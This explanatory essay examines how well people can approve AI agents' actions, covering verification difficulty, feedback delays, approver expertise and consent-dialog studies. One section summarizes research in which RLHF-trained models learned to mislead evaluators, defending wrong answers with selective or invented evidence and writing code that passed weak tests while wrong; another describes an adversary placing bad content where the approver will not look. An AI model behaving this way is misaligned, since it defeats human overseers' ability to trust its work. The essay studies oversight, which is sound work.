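People who discuss how to oversee AI often assume that checking work is easier than doing it. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that this intuition rests on a biased choice of examples. They come from NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The conjecture P ≠ NP implies that some of these problems are hard to solve, but it doesn't cover problems whose solutions are hard to check.

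Wentworth's counterexample is a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. Writing one is easy, since it can just print "hello" and end. But as Scientific American's *Why is Turing's halting problem unsolvable?* explains, Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can decide whether any given program will halt, so checking is impossible for someone who must handle every possible program.

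The first reply to the post objects that this compares making an easy example with judging the hardest one. Someone who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall can easily tell that a twelve-inch pile is tall enough. If the pile is barely over six inches, they can ask for a taller one. Similarly, someone who receives a program they can't understand can send it back.

For an approver, this means rejecting whatever they can't check. This rule can catch a large share of bad actions, but at first it also rejects many acceptable ones that are hard to follow. It works well if the agent can easily propose the same thing in a clearer form. Another commenter gives the example of HTML, the code behind web pages. It is hard to verify that a piece of HTML is harmless, so most sites don't accept it from users and offer a simpler format instead.

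The two sides also disagree about how good a check has to be. The first commenter pointed out that reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one, and that investigators often catch fraud with a small fraction of the effort that went into it. The other side answered that this is true only because nobody expects reviewers or investigators to catch everything. The first commenter accepted this for fraud but thought that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching it.

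Both positions can be right, depending on how much a missed harmful action costs. In the earlier example, asking approver A, who caught 70% of harmful actions, stopped being worthwhile once each harm cost more than about $3,050. A moderate catch rate is useful for the many mistakes that cost a few hundred dollars but inadequate where a single mistake could ruin the company.

Another reply is that problems are easier to check once someone has pointed them out. It is hard to tell whether a program has a security hole, but if someone says where the hole is, others can usually confirm it. Huang and colleagues' experiment supports this. After the specialists had judged the claims alone, they saw an AI agent's verdicts and evidence and could revise their own verdicts. Their accuracy rose to 80.4% in the first round and to 90.9% after two more rounds with stronger agents. In the first round, specialists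 who had been wrong accepted a correct agent's verdict about 80% of the time, and specialists who had been right resisted a wrong agent about 83% of the time. But on 11.2% of the claims, the specialist and the agent both started out wrong, and no specialist corrected the error. Debate, in which one AI system argues against another, also relies on problems being easier to confirm once they are pointed out. A critic who finds nothing gives much weaker evidence, as another commenter on Wentworth's post notes, because "there are no problems" is again a claim about every place a problem could be.

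### When the proposer benefits from a yes

Sending back unclear work protects an approver from confusion, but not from a proposal that looks clear and is wrong. An adversary will look for such proposals, and succeeds if the approver misses even one. In the example of the 400 emails, an adversary who knows which 20 the approver will read can put the bank details in one of the other 380, and the chance of finding them falls from 5% to zero. Choosing the 20 at random, after the agent has finished, restores it to 5%.

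An agent whose training rewards approval can produce the same effect without intending to deceive. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, though an automatic score usually replaces the human ratings during training. The researchers trained small models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs, then gave people three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

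After this training, the share of outputs that people approved rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, depending on the setup, though the outputs were hardly more often correct. In one of the reading setups, people accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before the training and 65.1% after it, counting only questions that the model got wrong both times. The share of wrong programs that people accepted rose by 18.3 points.

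The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Their programs were harder to read, contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for, and passed the evaluators' own tests despite being partly wrong. Those tests were simple and averaged only 2.4 per program, compared with 34 in the benchmark.

The experiment made this outcome rather likely for programs, because the training score rewarded passing the two simplest tests. Wen and colleagues chose that score to imitate how their evaluators judged. The models were also far weaker than current ones, and people with more time might have done better. The effect may therefore differ in size for today's agents. But the experiment is some evidence for the feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues feared, in which training on people's approvals makes the next approver's job harder.

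### Expensive checks and impossible ones

"Hard to verify" covers several different problems, and an approver with more time or money can solve only some of them.

*The check takes a lot of time or effort.* A definite answer exists, and reviewers can find it with enough work, as with most of the claims in Huang and colleagues' reports. More hours, better tools and a second expert all help. For some checks, reviewers only have to wait, because the outcome will eventually show the answer.

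Checking can be dangerous. The most direct way to find out whether a command destroys a database is to run it. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of AISI's alignment team, describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Testing a new drug on a patient is informative but may kill the patient, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may not predict its effects in the body. An approver can ask the agent to try the command on a copy of the database first, but the reliability of the approval then depends on how closely the copy resembles the original.

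Sometimes the information needed to check a piece of work isn't in the work itself. In the comments on a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth's side of the argument includes the example of a product that works only if all 100 workers do their parts correctly. The product fails, and the person who built one small connector can't tell whether the connector was the cause. Studying it more closely won't settle the question, and finding out would be a large project of its own.

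*The goal is unclear.* *Benchmarking Real Work* separates tasks that are hard to check because nobody has settled the goal from tasks whose goal is clear but hard to confirm. The same comments give the example of buying a refrigerator. A buyer can check the price and dimensions, but may not understand their own long-term preferences well enough to recognize the best choice, even when given a proof. In the post, Wentworth claims that most household goods are worse than they need to be in ways that buyers don't notice. One commenter replies that they have mostly found good design in popular products. More importantly for approval, the commenter adds that a buyer with limited time can be satisfied with a purchase that improves their life, even if a better one existed.

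Taste is a special case because only the user can check it. If an agent asks which of two logos the user prefers, the user's answer is the standard, and checking takes a second. An organization makes a mistake when it treats that answer as a check on a factual question, such as whether customers will recognize the logo.

When approvers can't judge a result, they often judge where it came from. *Can we safely automate alignment research* distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it, and says most real evaluations mix the two. An executive who approves the Canada memo because the same analyst has been right before is judging the analyst. That is reasonable if the earlier tasks were similar and someone learned how they turned out.

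### A pizza, some recipes and an aquarium

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) shows how these differences appear with a real agent. It reports three studies using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system in which an agent operates a web browser and the user can watch it, edit its plan and approve consequential actions. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

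In the first study, participants ran three set tasks at the same time. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors, participant and agent together failed at:

- one of nine attempts to put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart;
- five of ten attempts to find all the appetizers with tuna on a recipe site;
- ten of twelve attempts to calculate what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

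The cart shows the whole order on one screen, so it is easy to check whether the pizza is there. The only failure occurred when a participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The cart held two items, but the log listed three, and the participant believed the log.

The word "all" probably made the recipe task harder to check. A participant could open each recipe on the list and see that it contained tuna, but nothing on the list showed whether a recipe was missing. In most of the failures, the agent hadn't scrolled down to look through the appetizer section. Among the attempts that didn't count as failures, one result was fully correct, three were reasonable but incomplete, and one contained an error that the participant noticed but considered acceptable.

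The answer to the aquarium task was a single figure that depended on several others, so one wrong input could make it wrong without making it look odd. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. The task was also more ambiguous than it looked, because ticket prices changed from day to day. The participants who noticed this wanted to use different prices, such as the average or the weekend price. Only two participants realized that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, where residents pay a different price.

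The samples are very small, so the 95% confidence intervals for the failure rate are wide, at about 2% to 43% for the pizza, 24% to 76% for the recipes and 55% to 95% for the aquarium. The rates for the pizza and the aquarium probably differ, but the rate for the recipes could be close to either. The failure counts also combine the agent's mistakes with the participants' failure to notice them, so the aquarium may simply have been harder for the agent.

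The second study tested checking alone. Participants judged finished results using three kinds of summary. They recognized wrong results 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process seemed reasonable, which may be why the flowchart did worst. But each summary came with different tasks, which could explain part of the gap.

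In the third study, the researchers linked such a checklist to the agent's full record and compared it with the original interface. New participants judged eight results, half of them wrong. The researchers report differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, and treat 0.2 as small and 0.8 as large.

| | Original interface | New interface | Hedges' *g* (95% interval) |
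|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time to reject a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

Participants found errors faster with the new interface, though the interval is consistent with no difference. The time saving across all answers was smaller (*g* = −0.29). Participants were also more confident in their wrong answers.

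The catch rates, which can be calculated from the published averages, are more informative than the accuracy. With each interface, participants rejected 13 of 24 wrong answers, a catch rate of 54%. Accuracy was higher with the new interface only because participants rejected no correct answers, compared with two with the original. The likelihood ratio of a yes barely changed, from 0.50 to 0.46.

One reason may be that the new interface relied on the agent's account. If the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the checklist showed a green check mark. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that these marks may have added to the false confidence. One participant said they could check particular facts but had to trust that the agent's search was complete.

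### What an approver can certify

An approval should count only for what the approver was able to check. Answering yes to "Approve this report?" can mean approving hundreds of claims at once, whereas a person can check a narrower question such as "Do these three sources support the main finding?" The table shows how much a careful approval can establish, assuming the approver sees the relevant evidence and has time to use it.

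| Proposal | What a careful yes can certify | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A filled cart or a meeting time | The result meets the stated requirements | Requirements that nobody stated |
| Code with good tests | The code works in the cases that the tests cover | Other inputs and hidden behaviour |
| A long sum | The total, if the approver adds the numbers again | Whether they were the right numbers to add |
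| A savings calculation | The arithmetic, and each input traced to its source | Assumptions that the agent didn't disclose |
| "These are all the recipes" | Each listed recipe qualifies | Missing recipes, unless an independent count exists |
| An essay full of claims | The claims that the approver looked up | All the others |
| "This script is safe to run" | No harm in the places the approver examined | Harm elsewhere, especially if someone has hidden it |
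| A strategy memo | The figures are right and the approver wants to go ahead | Whether the strategy will work |

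## When the consequences appear

A company that opens an office in Canada may need three years to learn whether opening it was a good idea. The director who approved the plan had only a forecast to judge it by.

Delay harms approval because the approver has to predict an action's effect instead of observing it, and can't learn from a mistaken approval until the harm appears. In the earlier example, approver A let through six harmful actions in every 1,000. If A answers 1,000 requests a month and harm takes six months to appear, A will have approved about 36 harmful actions before hearing about the first.

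A delay in consequences matters less when the approver can tell at the time whether the action is correct. A contract sent to someone with the same name as the intended recipient may not cause trouble for months, but an approver who can see the address can catch the mistake right away.

### Who sees the outcome

Even when an outcome becomes known, the approver may not be the person who sees it. There are four possibilities:

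- *The approver sees it at once.* An agent moves a meeting, and the new time appears in the calendar.
- *The approver hears about it later.* An agent pays an invoice, and three weeks afterwards the supplier writes to the approver that no money has arrived.
- *Somebody else sees it later.* An agent tells a customer that the warranty covers a repair. The repair shop charges the customer anyway, the customer complains to the support desk, and the person who approved the message never hears about it.
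- *Nobody sees it.* An agent books an expensive courier, and nobody ever learns that another firm would have done the job for half the price.

Economists sort goods in a similar way. In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which a buyer can judge by inspecting them before the purchase, from experience goods, which a buyer can judge only afterwards. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an example of an experience good. Darby and Karni, in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), added credence goods, which a buyer may be unable to judge even after using them. Car repairs are the usual example. As *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* points out, new brake shoes work just as well whether or not the old ones needed replacing. Bad outcomes can be equally uninformative, since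 a tooth that hurts today may have been healthy at the last check-up.

A proposal is like a search good if the approver can judge it before answering, and like an experience good if they see the outcome afterward. The warranty message is an experience good for the customer but a credence good for the approver. Shoppers usually experience the results of their purchases, but approvers in an organization are often not the ones affected by their decisions.

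*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes three ways a seller of credence goods can cheat: doing too little, doing more than the buyer needs, or charging for work that never happened. Similar problems can arise with an agent, whether or not anyone intends to cheat. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to speed up a slow web page and approves its proposal to rewrite the code that accesses the database. The page becomes fast, but the user still doesn't know whether changing one line would have been enough.

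Customers sometimes ask a mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk. The part proves that the mechanic replaced something, but the customer must be able to recognize a worn part to tell from it whether the repair was necessary. Similarly, a log can prove that the agent rewrote the code, but the user needs other evidence, such as measurements of what made the page slow, to judge whether the rewrite was necessary. Being able to judge the need seems to matter. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. Physicians' families may also be healthier, so their knowledge may not explain the whole gap.

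Sometimes the agent can find out before approval what the approver would otherwise learn too late. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026) gives the example of a caterer whose listing doesn't mention a guest's dietary restriction. An agent can ask the caterer about the restriction before the user approves the booking, so the guest doesn't discover a problem at dinner.

### When experience makes people better judges

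When nobody can look up the answer in advance, approval depends on the approver's judgment. Psychologists have long disagreed about how far to trust such judgment. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein studied people whose intuition works, such as fire crew commanders. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the two tried to identify where they disagreed and found that they agreed on most points.

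They concluded that people develop skilled intuition only when two conditions are both met. The environment has to be regular, so that signs people can observe now have a stable relationship with what happens later. People also have to be able to learn those signs through long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Firefighting and caring for sick infants meet these conditions fairly well. Predicting share prices doesn't, because if public information reliably predicted a price, the price would already reflect it. Long-term political forecasting doesn't either. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed experts' forecasts for about fifteen years and found that the experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

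The two conditions need different remedies. Faster reports of outcomes can help someone who approves supplier payments, because fraudulent invoices may have features in common. They wouldn't help much with picking shares, because there is little for the approver to learn.

Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under particular conditions. Part of the earlier disagreement came from the choice of professions. According to Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, decision researchers had mostly studied experts who judge human behavior, while cognitive scientists had mostly studied experts in fields such as physics. Kahneman and Klein summarize the professions he compared:

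| Evidence of real expertise | Poor performance despite experience | Some of each |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

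Shanteau found that experts did better when outcomes were predictable, when they had a lot of experience and good feedback, and when the thing they judged didn't change while they were judging it. These features tend to occur together, so his comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from feedback. For example, grain inspectors get clearer feedback than personnel selectors, but personnel selectors also have to judge people who prepare for the interview.

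The professions with mixed results are the most relevant to approval steps. Auditors can be good at checking unpaid customer invoices but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. Someone who approves code changes may see within seconds whether the program runs, but a security hole may stay hidden for a year. They therefore get plenty of practice at judging whether code will run and almost none at judging whether it is secure. They can't reliably use their confidence to tell which judgment they are skilled at, because people who lack skill can still have compelling intuitions.

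All this research concerns intuition, which an approver doesn't need when they can call the supplier to confirm a bank account. But people who answer an approval prompt within seconds, as many of Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did, can't have made such a call first.

### Learning from a filtered record

Feedback can also be fast and misleading. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of an early twentieth-century New York physician famous for detecting typhoid before the symptoms were clear. The physician examined patients' tongues by hand and predicted typhoid. The predictions were always right because the physician's hands were spreading the disease.

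Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment "kind" if feedback is accurate, plentiful and clearly linked to the judgment it concerns, and "wicked" if feedback is poor, misleading or missing. Hogarth and colleagues compare the cases a person learns from with the cases they later judge. The environment is still kind if the two differ only by chance, but if they differ systematically, more experience might not help.

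Their main example is a manager who uses a test to hire people. The manager sees how the successful candidates perform but never learns how the rejected ones would have done. An approver has the same problem, because a rejected action doesn't happen. Even if A learned the outcome of every approved action, A would find six harmful ones among the 937 and learn nothing about the 63 rejected. A couldn't calculate their own catch rate or false-alarm rate, since both depend on knowing which rejected actions would have been harmful. A low number of bad outcomes could mean that A is a good approver or that the agent rarely proposes anything harmful.

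The approver's experience can also go out of date. In another version of the example, the local university lowers its admission standards and the best candidates stop applying, but the manager doesn't know. A software update can make an approver's experience outdated in the same way, by changing the mistakes an agent tends to make. In a third version, the people who get the job also get excellent mentors, so they perform well partly because the manager chose them. A director who approves a project and then supervises it closely may give the original decision too much credit for the project's success.

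### A formula for the cost of waiting

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu make delay central to the cost of human verification. In slightly simpler notation, their formula is

cost to verify = *w*(*S*) × *t* / *S*

- *t* is the feedback delay.
- *S* is the verifier's stock of experience. Experienced people can partly anticipate the outcome, so dividing by *S* shortens the effective wait.
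- *w*(*S*) is the value of the verifier's time. It depends on *S* because experienced people usually cost more.

In the model, a task is affordable to verify only if verification costs less than a budget *B*, the most that anyone would pay for safety on that task.

The economists count time in which the verifier does nothing as part of verification because the verifier remains responsible for the outcome as long as an error could be hidden. In their examples, a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run) reports an error within milliseconds, while a venture capital investment takes years to succeed or fail.

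The next table applies the formula to three tasks, using invented values. The ordinary reviewer has an experience score of 2 and earns $65 an hour. The expert has a score of 4 and earns $150.

| Task | Feedback delay | Ordinary reviewer | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a compiler error | 0.1 seconds | $0.0009 | $0.001 |
| Payment that the customer later disputes | 45 days | $35,100 | $40,500 |
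| Hiring decision | 1 year | $284,700 | $328,500 |

The payment's 45 days are 1,080 hours, so the formula gives 1,080 × $65 / 2 = $35,100. Nobody spends that much checking a payment. The figure is so high because the formula counts the full wage for every hour of waiting, day and night, even though one person can be responsible for hundreds of payments at once. The ratios make more sense than the dollar amounts. With the same reviewer, the hiring decision costs about eight times as much to verify as the payment because its outcome takes about eight times as long to appear.

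The expert costs about 15% more than the ordinary reviewer on every task, because the wage rises faster than the experience score. Catalini, Hui and Wu call this possibility "verification cost disease". The expert would be cheaper at $100 an hour.

The economists assumed this formula rather than estimating it from data. It is reasonable to expect verification to cost more when outcomes take longer to appear, but nobody has shown that the cost doubles when the delay doubles, or that twice as much experience halves the effective wait. Experience has no obvious unit. The formula also leaves out the work of checking, so a long sum and a sudoku would cost the same to verify if their errors appeared equally fast.

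Two of the assumptions conflict with the research on expertise. The model gives each person a single stock of experience for all tasks, but an auditor can be skilled with invoices and poor at spotting fraud. Its equation for how experience grows includes study, practice and forgetting but not feedback delay, which implies that people learn as quickly from venture investments as from compiler errors. If Kahneman and Klein are right, slow feedback also keeps *S* low, so the model probably understates how much harder verification becomes as delays grow.

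### Delay and reversibility

A long delay doesn't always call for approval in advance, because some slow mistakes are easy to undo. The table separates the two features.

| | Someone can undo it | Nobody can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| **The effect shows quickly** | Moving a meeting or renaming a shared folder. Let the agent act and correct mistakes. | Emailing a customer list to another company, or deleting files that have no backup. Ask first. |
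| **The effect shows slowly** | Changing the wording of a sign-up page. Let the agent act, keep the old version and set a date to look at the results. | Destroying old research samples, or signing a ten-year lease with no way out. Ask first, and allow time for a proper review. |

For a slow but reversible action, the expected loss from letting the agent go ahead is roughly

expected loss = *b* × (*h* × *t* + *u*)

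where *b* is the base rate, *h* is the harm per day, *t* is the number of days until someone notices and reverses the action, and *u* is the cost of undoing it. Suppose one in ten new versions of a sign-up page loses the company $5 a day, someone notices after 30 days, and restoring the old wording costs $10. The expected loss is 0.1 × ($150 + $10), or $16. An approver who can't predict which wording will do worse won't reduce that loss except by blocking good versions as well. Trying the new wording for a month gives the company a better answer.

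If a bad version lost $500 a day, the expected loss would be about $1,500, and even a moderately skilled approver could be worth asking. The argument for going ahead without approval therefore holds only if the daily harm is small and somebody looks at the results. If nobody looks, *t* has no limit.

The chance to undo the action also has to last longer than the feedback delay. If a company's trash folder empties after 30 days and the accountant first needs a deleted file after 90, nobody learns that the deletion was a mistake until it's too late to undo it. In the earlier backup example, changing the schedule back takes a minute but doesn't recover the data once the disk has failed. Whoever classifies an action should therefore ask whether people can undo its consequences as well as the action itself.

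When an irreversible action has fast consequences, such as emailing the customer list, people may learn about the mistake within minutes, but by then the other company has the data. Only a check beforehand can prevent the harm. The quick feedback still helps the approver judge later emails, so approval has a good chance of becoming more informative with practice. Irreversible actions with slow consequences are the hardest case, because they most need approval but give approvers the least feedback to learn from.

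### Finding out sooner

Organizations can reduce the effects of delay by looking for early signs, releasing an action in stages or reporting outcomes back to the approver.

A long wait for the consequences can be unimportant if there are good early signs. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could recognize dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, but couldn't at first explain how. Researchers asked them about specific incidents and identified the signs, including some that medical publications hadn't yet described and a few that were the opposite of the signs in adults. They later turned the results into training for new nurses. A company could interview its best approvers in the same way. They may have noticed, for example, that a fraudulent invoice often comes with a new bank account and a reason to hurry.

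A statistical formula may use weak signs better than a person can. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology, in which formulas did better than clinicians in 63 studies, clinicians did better in eight, and the rest showed no difference. Much of the formulas' advantage comes from consistency, because people often judge the same case differently on different days. Kahneman and Klein recommend formulas for approving personal loans, partly because defaults are rare. Harmful actions by agents are often rare too. But building a formula takes many similar cases with known outcomes, so somebody still has to wait for those outcomes and record them.

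Approvers can also practice on old cases. Hogarth and Soyer let people watch the results of chance processes one after another, and the participants then gave quite accurate answers to probability problems that people usually get wrong. An approver could work through last year's payments in an afternoon, learning after each answer what had happened. This remedy is less certain than the experiment might suggest, because old payments are good practice only if the agent still makes the same kinds of mistakes.

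Releasing an action in stages limits the harm done while people wait for the consequences. In the earlier example, an approver could let the agent send 20 of the 400 customer emails and see what happens before approving the rest. If 40 of the 400 quote the wrong price, the first 20 will probably include at least one of them, but the approver will hear about it only if a customer complains. If each affected customer has a one-in-four chance of complaining within a week, the chance of a warning in that week is only about 40%. Waiting longer may bring more complaints, but it also lengthens each stage. For a hiring decision that takes a year to judge, a one-week trial shows very little. Some actions, such as signing a lease, can't be done in stages.

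The remaining option is to find out later what happened and tell the approver. This mainly helps when somebody else already knows the outcome, as the support desk did with the warranty message. The organization has to record which approval led to which complaint, and the report should show the approver the original prompt, since few people remember one answer among thousands. It should also cover a random sample of approvals, including those that turned out well, because an approver who hears only about bad outcomes may become stricter about everything. Agents can do some of this work. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* notes that they make it easier to collect and summarize people's experiences after a transaction.

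If nobody will ever see the outcome, an independent expert can examine a sample of the work instead. A second engineer could spend an hour finding out whether the slow web page had needed new database code. *Trademark Search, Artificial Intelligence and the Role of the Private Sector* (2026) quotes the economist Cathy Wessells, who writes that buyers of credence goods generally trust an independent third party more than the producer. The third party can still be wrong, but an engineer who didn't propose the rewrite has less reason to defend it.

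People don't always change their minds when they get such reports. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. An approver may also go on trusting their own judgment after an audit, so the results should also go to whoever decides whether to keep the approval step.

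## How opacity and repetition lead people to approve without reading

An approver can have a result that is easy to check and feedback that arrives within minutes, and still say yes without looking. A common explanation is opacity: people can't follow what the agent proposes, so they stop trying and click. That is plausible, and most people have agreed to terms they couldn't have explained. But the prompts that people wave through usually have several faults at once, and evidence about one fault is easy to mistake for evidence about another. At least four causes need separating:

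- *Opaque content.* The command `python3 setup.py` is short, but the approver can't tell from it what the script will do.
- *Length.* A list of 300 calendar changes in plain English is easy to understand, but few people will read to the end.
- *Repetition.* "Read notes.txt?" is short and clear, but the approver has answered sixty questions like it since breakfast.
- *A design that favours yes.* Pressing Enter approves, while refusing takes two clicks and a written reason.

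Opacity and repetition also need different remedies. A person who can't tell what `setup.py` does still won't know if they are asked less often, and plainer wording won't help much with the sixty-first question about a text file.

### What to do with a prompt that reveals nothing

Failing to understand a request doesn't automatically lead to a yes, since a baffled person could just as well refuse. Suppose a prompt looks the same for harmful and acceptable actions. The approver then has only the base rate and the costs to go on. In the notation used earlier, approving costs less on average than refusing when

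*b* × *H* < (1 − *b*) × *W*

If 2% of actions are harmful, a reviewer can't tell which, and refusing a harmless one costs $20, then approving everything costs less on average than refusing everything unless a harmful action costs more than $980. Opacity should therefore lead reviewers to approve everything where harm seems rare and refusing is a nuisance, and to refuse everything where harm seems likely.

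Similar reasoning can explain why people don't read approval prompts. Reading takes time and is worthwhile only if it might change their decision. If studying an opaque prompt would catch hardly any more harmful actions than skipping it, skipping it is sensible.

A person who weighed the trade-offs would behave this way, but real people may not. To test this, researchers would have to change how understandable a request is while keeping its length, frequency and buttons the same. Most of the well-known studies of consent forms, permissions and warnings changed something else.

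### Long terms and short attention

In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 people to join a fictitious social network. About three quarters skipped the privacy policy with a "quick join" option. Everyone saw the terms of service, which take at least 15 minutes to read, but people spent an average of 51 seconds on them. Nearly all agreed to the terms, and 98% missed one clause that let the network share their data with employers and the US National Security Agency and another that let it take their first-born child as payment.

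The study doesn't show whether length or opacity kept people from reading the terms, because it didn't compare long terms with short ones, or clear terms with obscure ones. Length seems the likelier cause, since anyone who reached the clause about a first-born child would have understood it. But some people may have skipped the terms because they expected legal jargon, in which case opacity deterred them before they had read a word.

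A randomized experiment comes closer to varying opacity. Ma, Rajtmajer and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, recruited 293 parents of children aged three to eight and asked them to decide whether a child could use a learning website. All of them received the full privacy policy and then took a quiz with six questions. A score of at least 80%, which meant five correct answers, counted as understanding. The researchers assigned each parent to one of six versions:

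| Version | Passed the quiz on the first attempt |
|---|---|
| Plain text | 8 of 46 (17.4%) |
| Key statements highlighted | 9 of 47 (19.1%) |
| Highlighted, with explanations in simpler language | 10 of 48 (20.8%) |
| Plain text, then slides that parents had to view for at least five seconds each | 20 of 48 (41.7%) |
| Highlighted, in six timed sections | 15 of 49 (30.6%) |
| Highlighted, in six timed sections, with explanations | 8 of 55 (14.5%) |

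The simpler explanations came closest to addressing opacity directly, but they didn't visibly help. The two highlighted versions without explanations had a combined pass rate of 25.0%, against 17.5% for the two with explanations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations also gave parents more to read. The slides did best, but they combined a visual recap of the key terms with a second look and an enforced wait, so it's unclear which of these mattered. After correction for multiple comparisons, the only reliable difference was between the slides and the timed sections with explanations.

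Parents greatly overestimated how much of the policy they had taken in. Those in the plain-text group spent a median of ten seconds on it. Yet in the exit survey, they agreed 81.5% of the time with the statements that they had fully read the policy and that they understood its terms.

The main result concerns the three groups in which parents could consent whatever their quiz score. The published percentages imply that 107 of the 110 parents who failed the quiz (97.3%) consented, as did 31 of the 32 who passed. Consent in these groups was therefore no evidence of understanding, but there is also no sign that understanding would have changed anyone's answer. All the parents were playing a role and judging the same policy, for a website the researchers had built, and that policy may have been fine. The study would have needed a bad policy to test whether understanding helps people refuse one.

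In the other three groups, parents had to pass the quiz before they could consent, and those who failed had to review the policy and retake it. Everyone who passed in the slides group consented, but only 70.8% and 79.3% of those who passed did so in the two groups with simpler explanations. The explanations may have made the terms clear enough to put some parents off. But parents in those two groups were also the most likely to call the process a burden, so they may just have been annoyed.

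### Wording and buttons

The effect of design is easier to isolate, because researchers can change a button without changing the decision. In *Trained to accept?* (2010), Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell tested 12 variations of a typical consent dialog in a field experiment with 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite requests and button text that indicated a voluntary decision both made people less likely to consent, contrary to what social psychology would have suggested.

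Böhme and Köpsell's explanation is that people had learned to click through licence agreements, the long legal texts shown during software installation. People accepted the dialog more readily the more it looked like one of these agreements, and a polite request made it look less like one. The researchers distinguished considered answers from automatic ones by how long people took to answer and whether they consulted the online help.

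The researchers varied the presentation, not how hard the content was to understand, and they inferred the habit instead of creating it. If they are right, though, people can carry a habit from one kind of dialog to another. A user may then automatically say yes to a new agent's first approval prompt if it looks like the thousands of boxes they have already dismissed.

Hiding an option has a larger effect than changing its appearance. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024), in *Data Sharing and Website Competition*, studied cookie banners, which ask visitors whether a website may store small files that can track them. Participants installed a browser extension that showed one of six banner designs, chosen at random for each site. On sites the researchers selected, participants rejected all cookies in 23% of their answers to a neutral banner. Moving "reject all" behind a settings button reduced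 rejections by 17 percentage points. Changing the order of the buttons or graying some of them out changed acceptance by less than four points.

Because the extension assigned the designs at random and the underlying choice stayed the same, this is good evidence that design changes people's answers. Opacity doesn't explain the effect, since hiding the "reject" button doesn't change how well people understand cookies.

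Many participants also closed the banner without choosing. *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025), a later version of the study, reports that 52.2% wrongly believed that closing it meant rejecting cookies, while most US websites treat it as acceptance. An approval step also needs a rule for closed prompts, because treating them as a yes would record approvals that nobody gave.

### Habituation

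Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps happening without consequence. For example, a person who moves next to a railway soon stops noticing the trains. People use the looser term "approval fatigue" for habituation, for tiredness, and for having learned that the answer is nearly always yes. The distinction matters because a tired approver recovers after a rest, while a habituated one may start paying attention again when the prompt changes. If an approver has correctly learned that harmful requests are rare, neither rest nor a redesigned prompt will change that belief.

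Early Android phones show how hard the three are to tell apart. Before installing an app, users saw a page listing its permissions, such as reading text messages or finding the phone's location, and had to accept all of them or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users online and watched 25 others choose and install apps on their own phones (*Android Permissions*, 2012).

In the survey, 17.5% of respondents said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app. The rate in the laboratory study was nearly the same. Of the 24 people included in that analysis, four looked at the permissions, ten knew about them but didn't look, and ten didn't know the page listed permissions. Two of the last ten had never read the page because they thought it contained legal terms.

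Survey respondents also understood the permissions poorly. Each answered three questions about what particular permissions allowed, and only eight of 302 got all three right. The headings misled some of them. The permission to place phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money", and 31.8% of respondents thought it let the app charge purchases to their credit card.

People who said they looked at permissions scored higher on understanding them, at 30.3% against 18.6%. Poor understanding may lead people to ignore permissions, or ignoring them may keep people from learning what they mean. Felt and colleagues didn't vary the wording between users, so their results can't show which came first.

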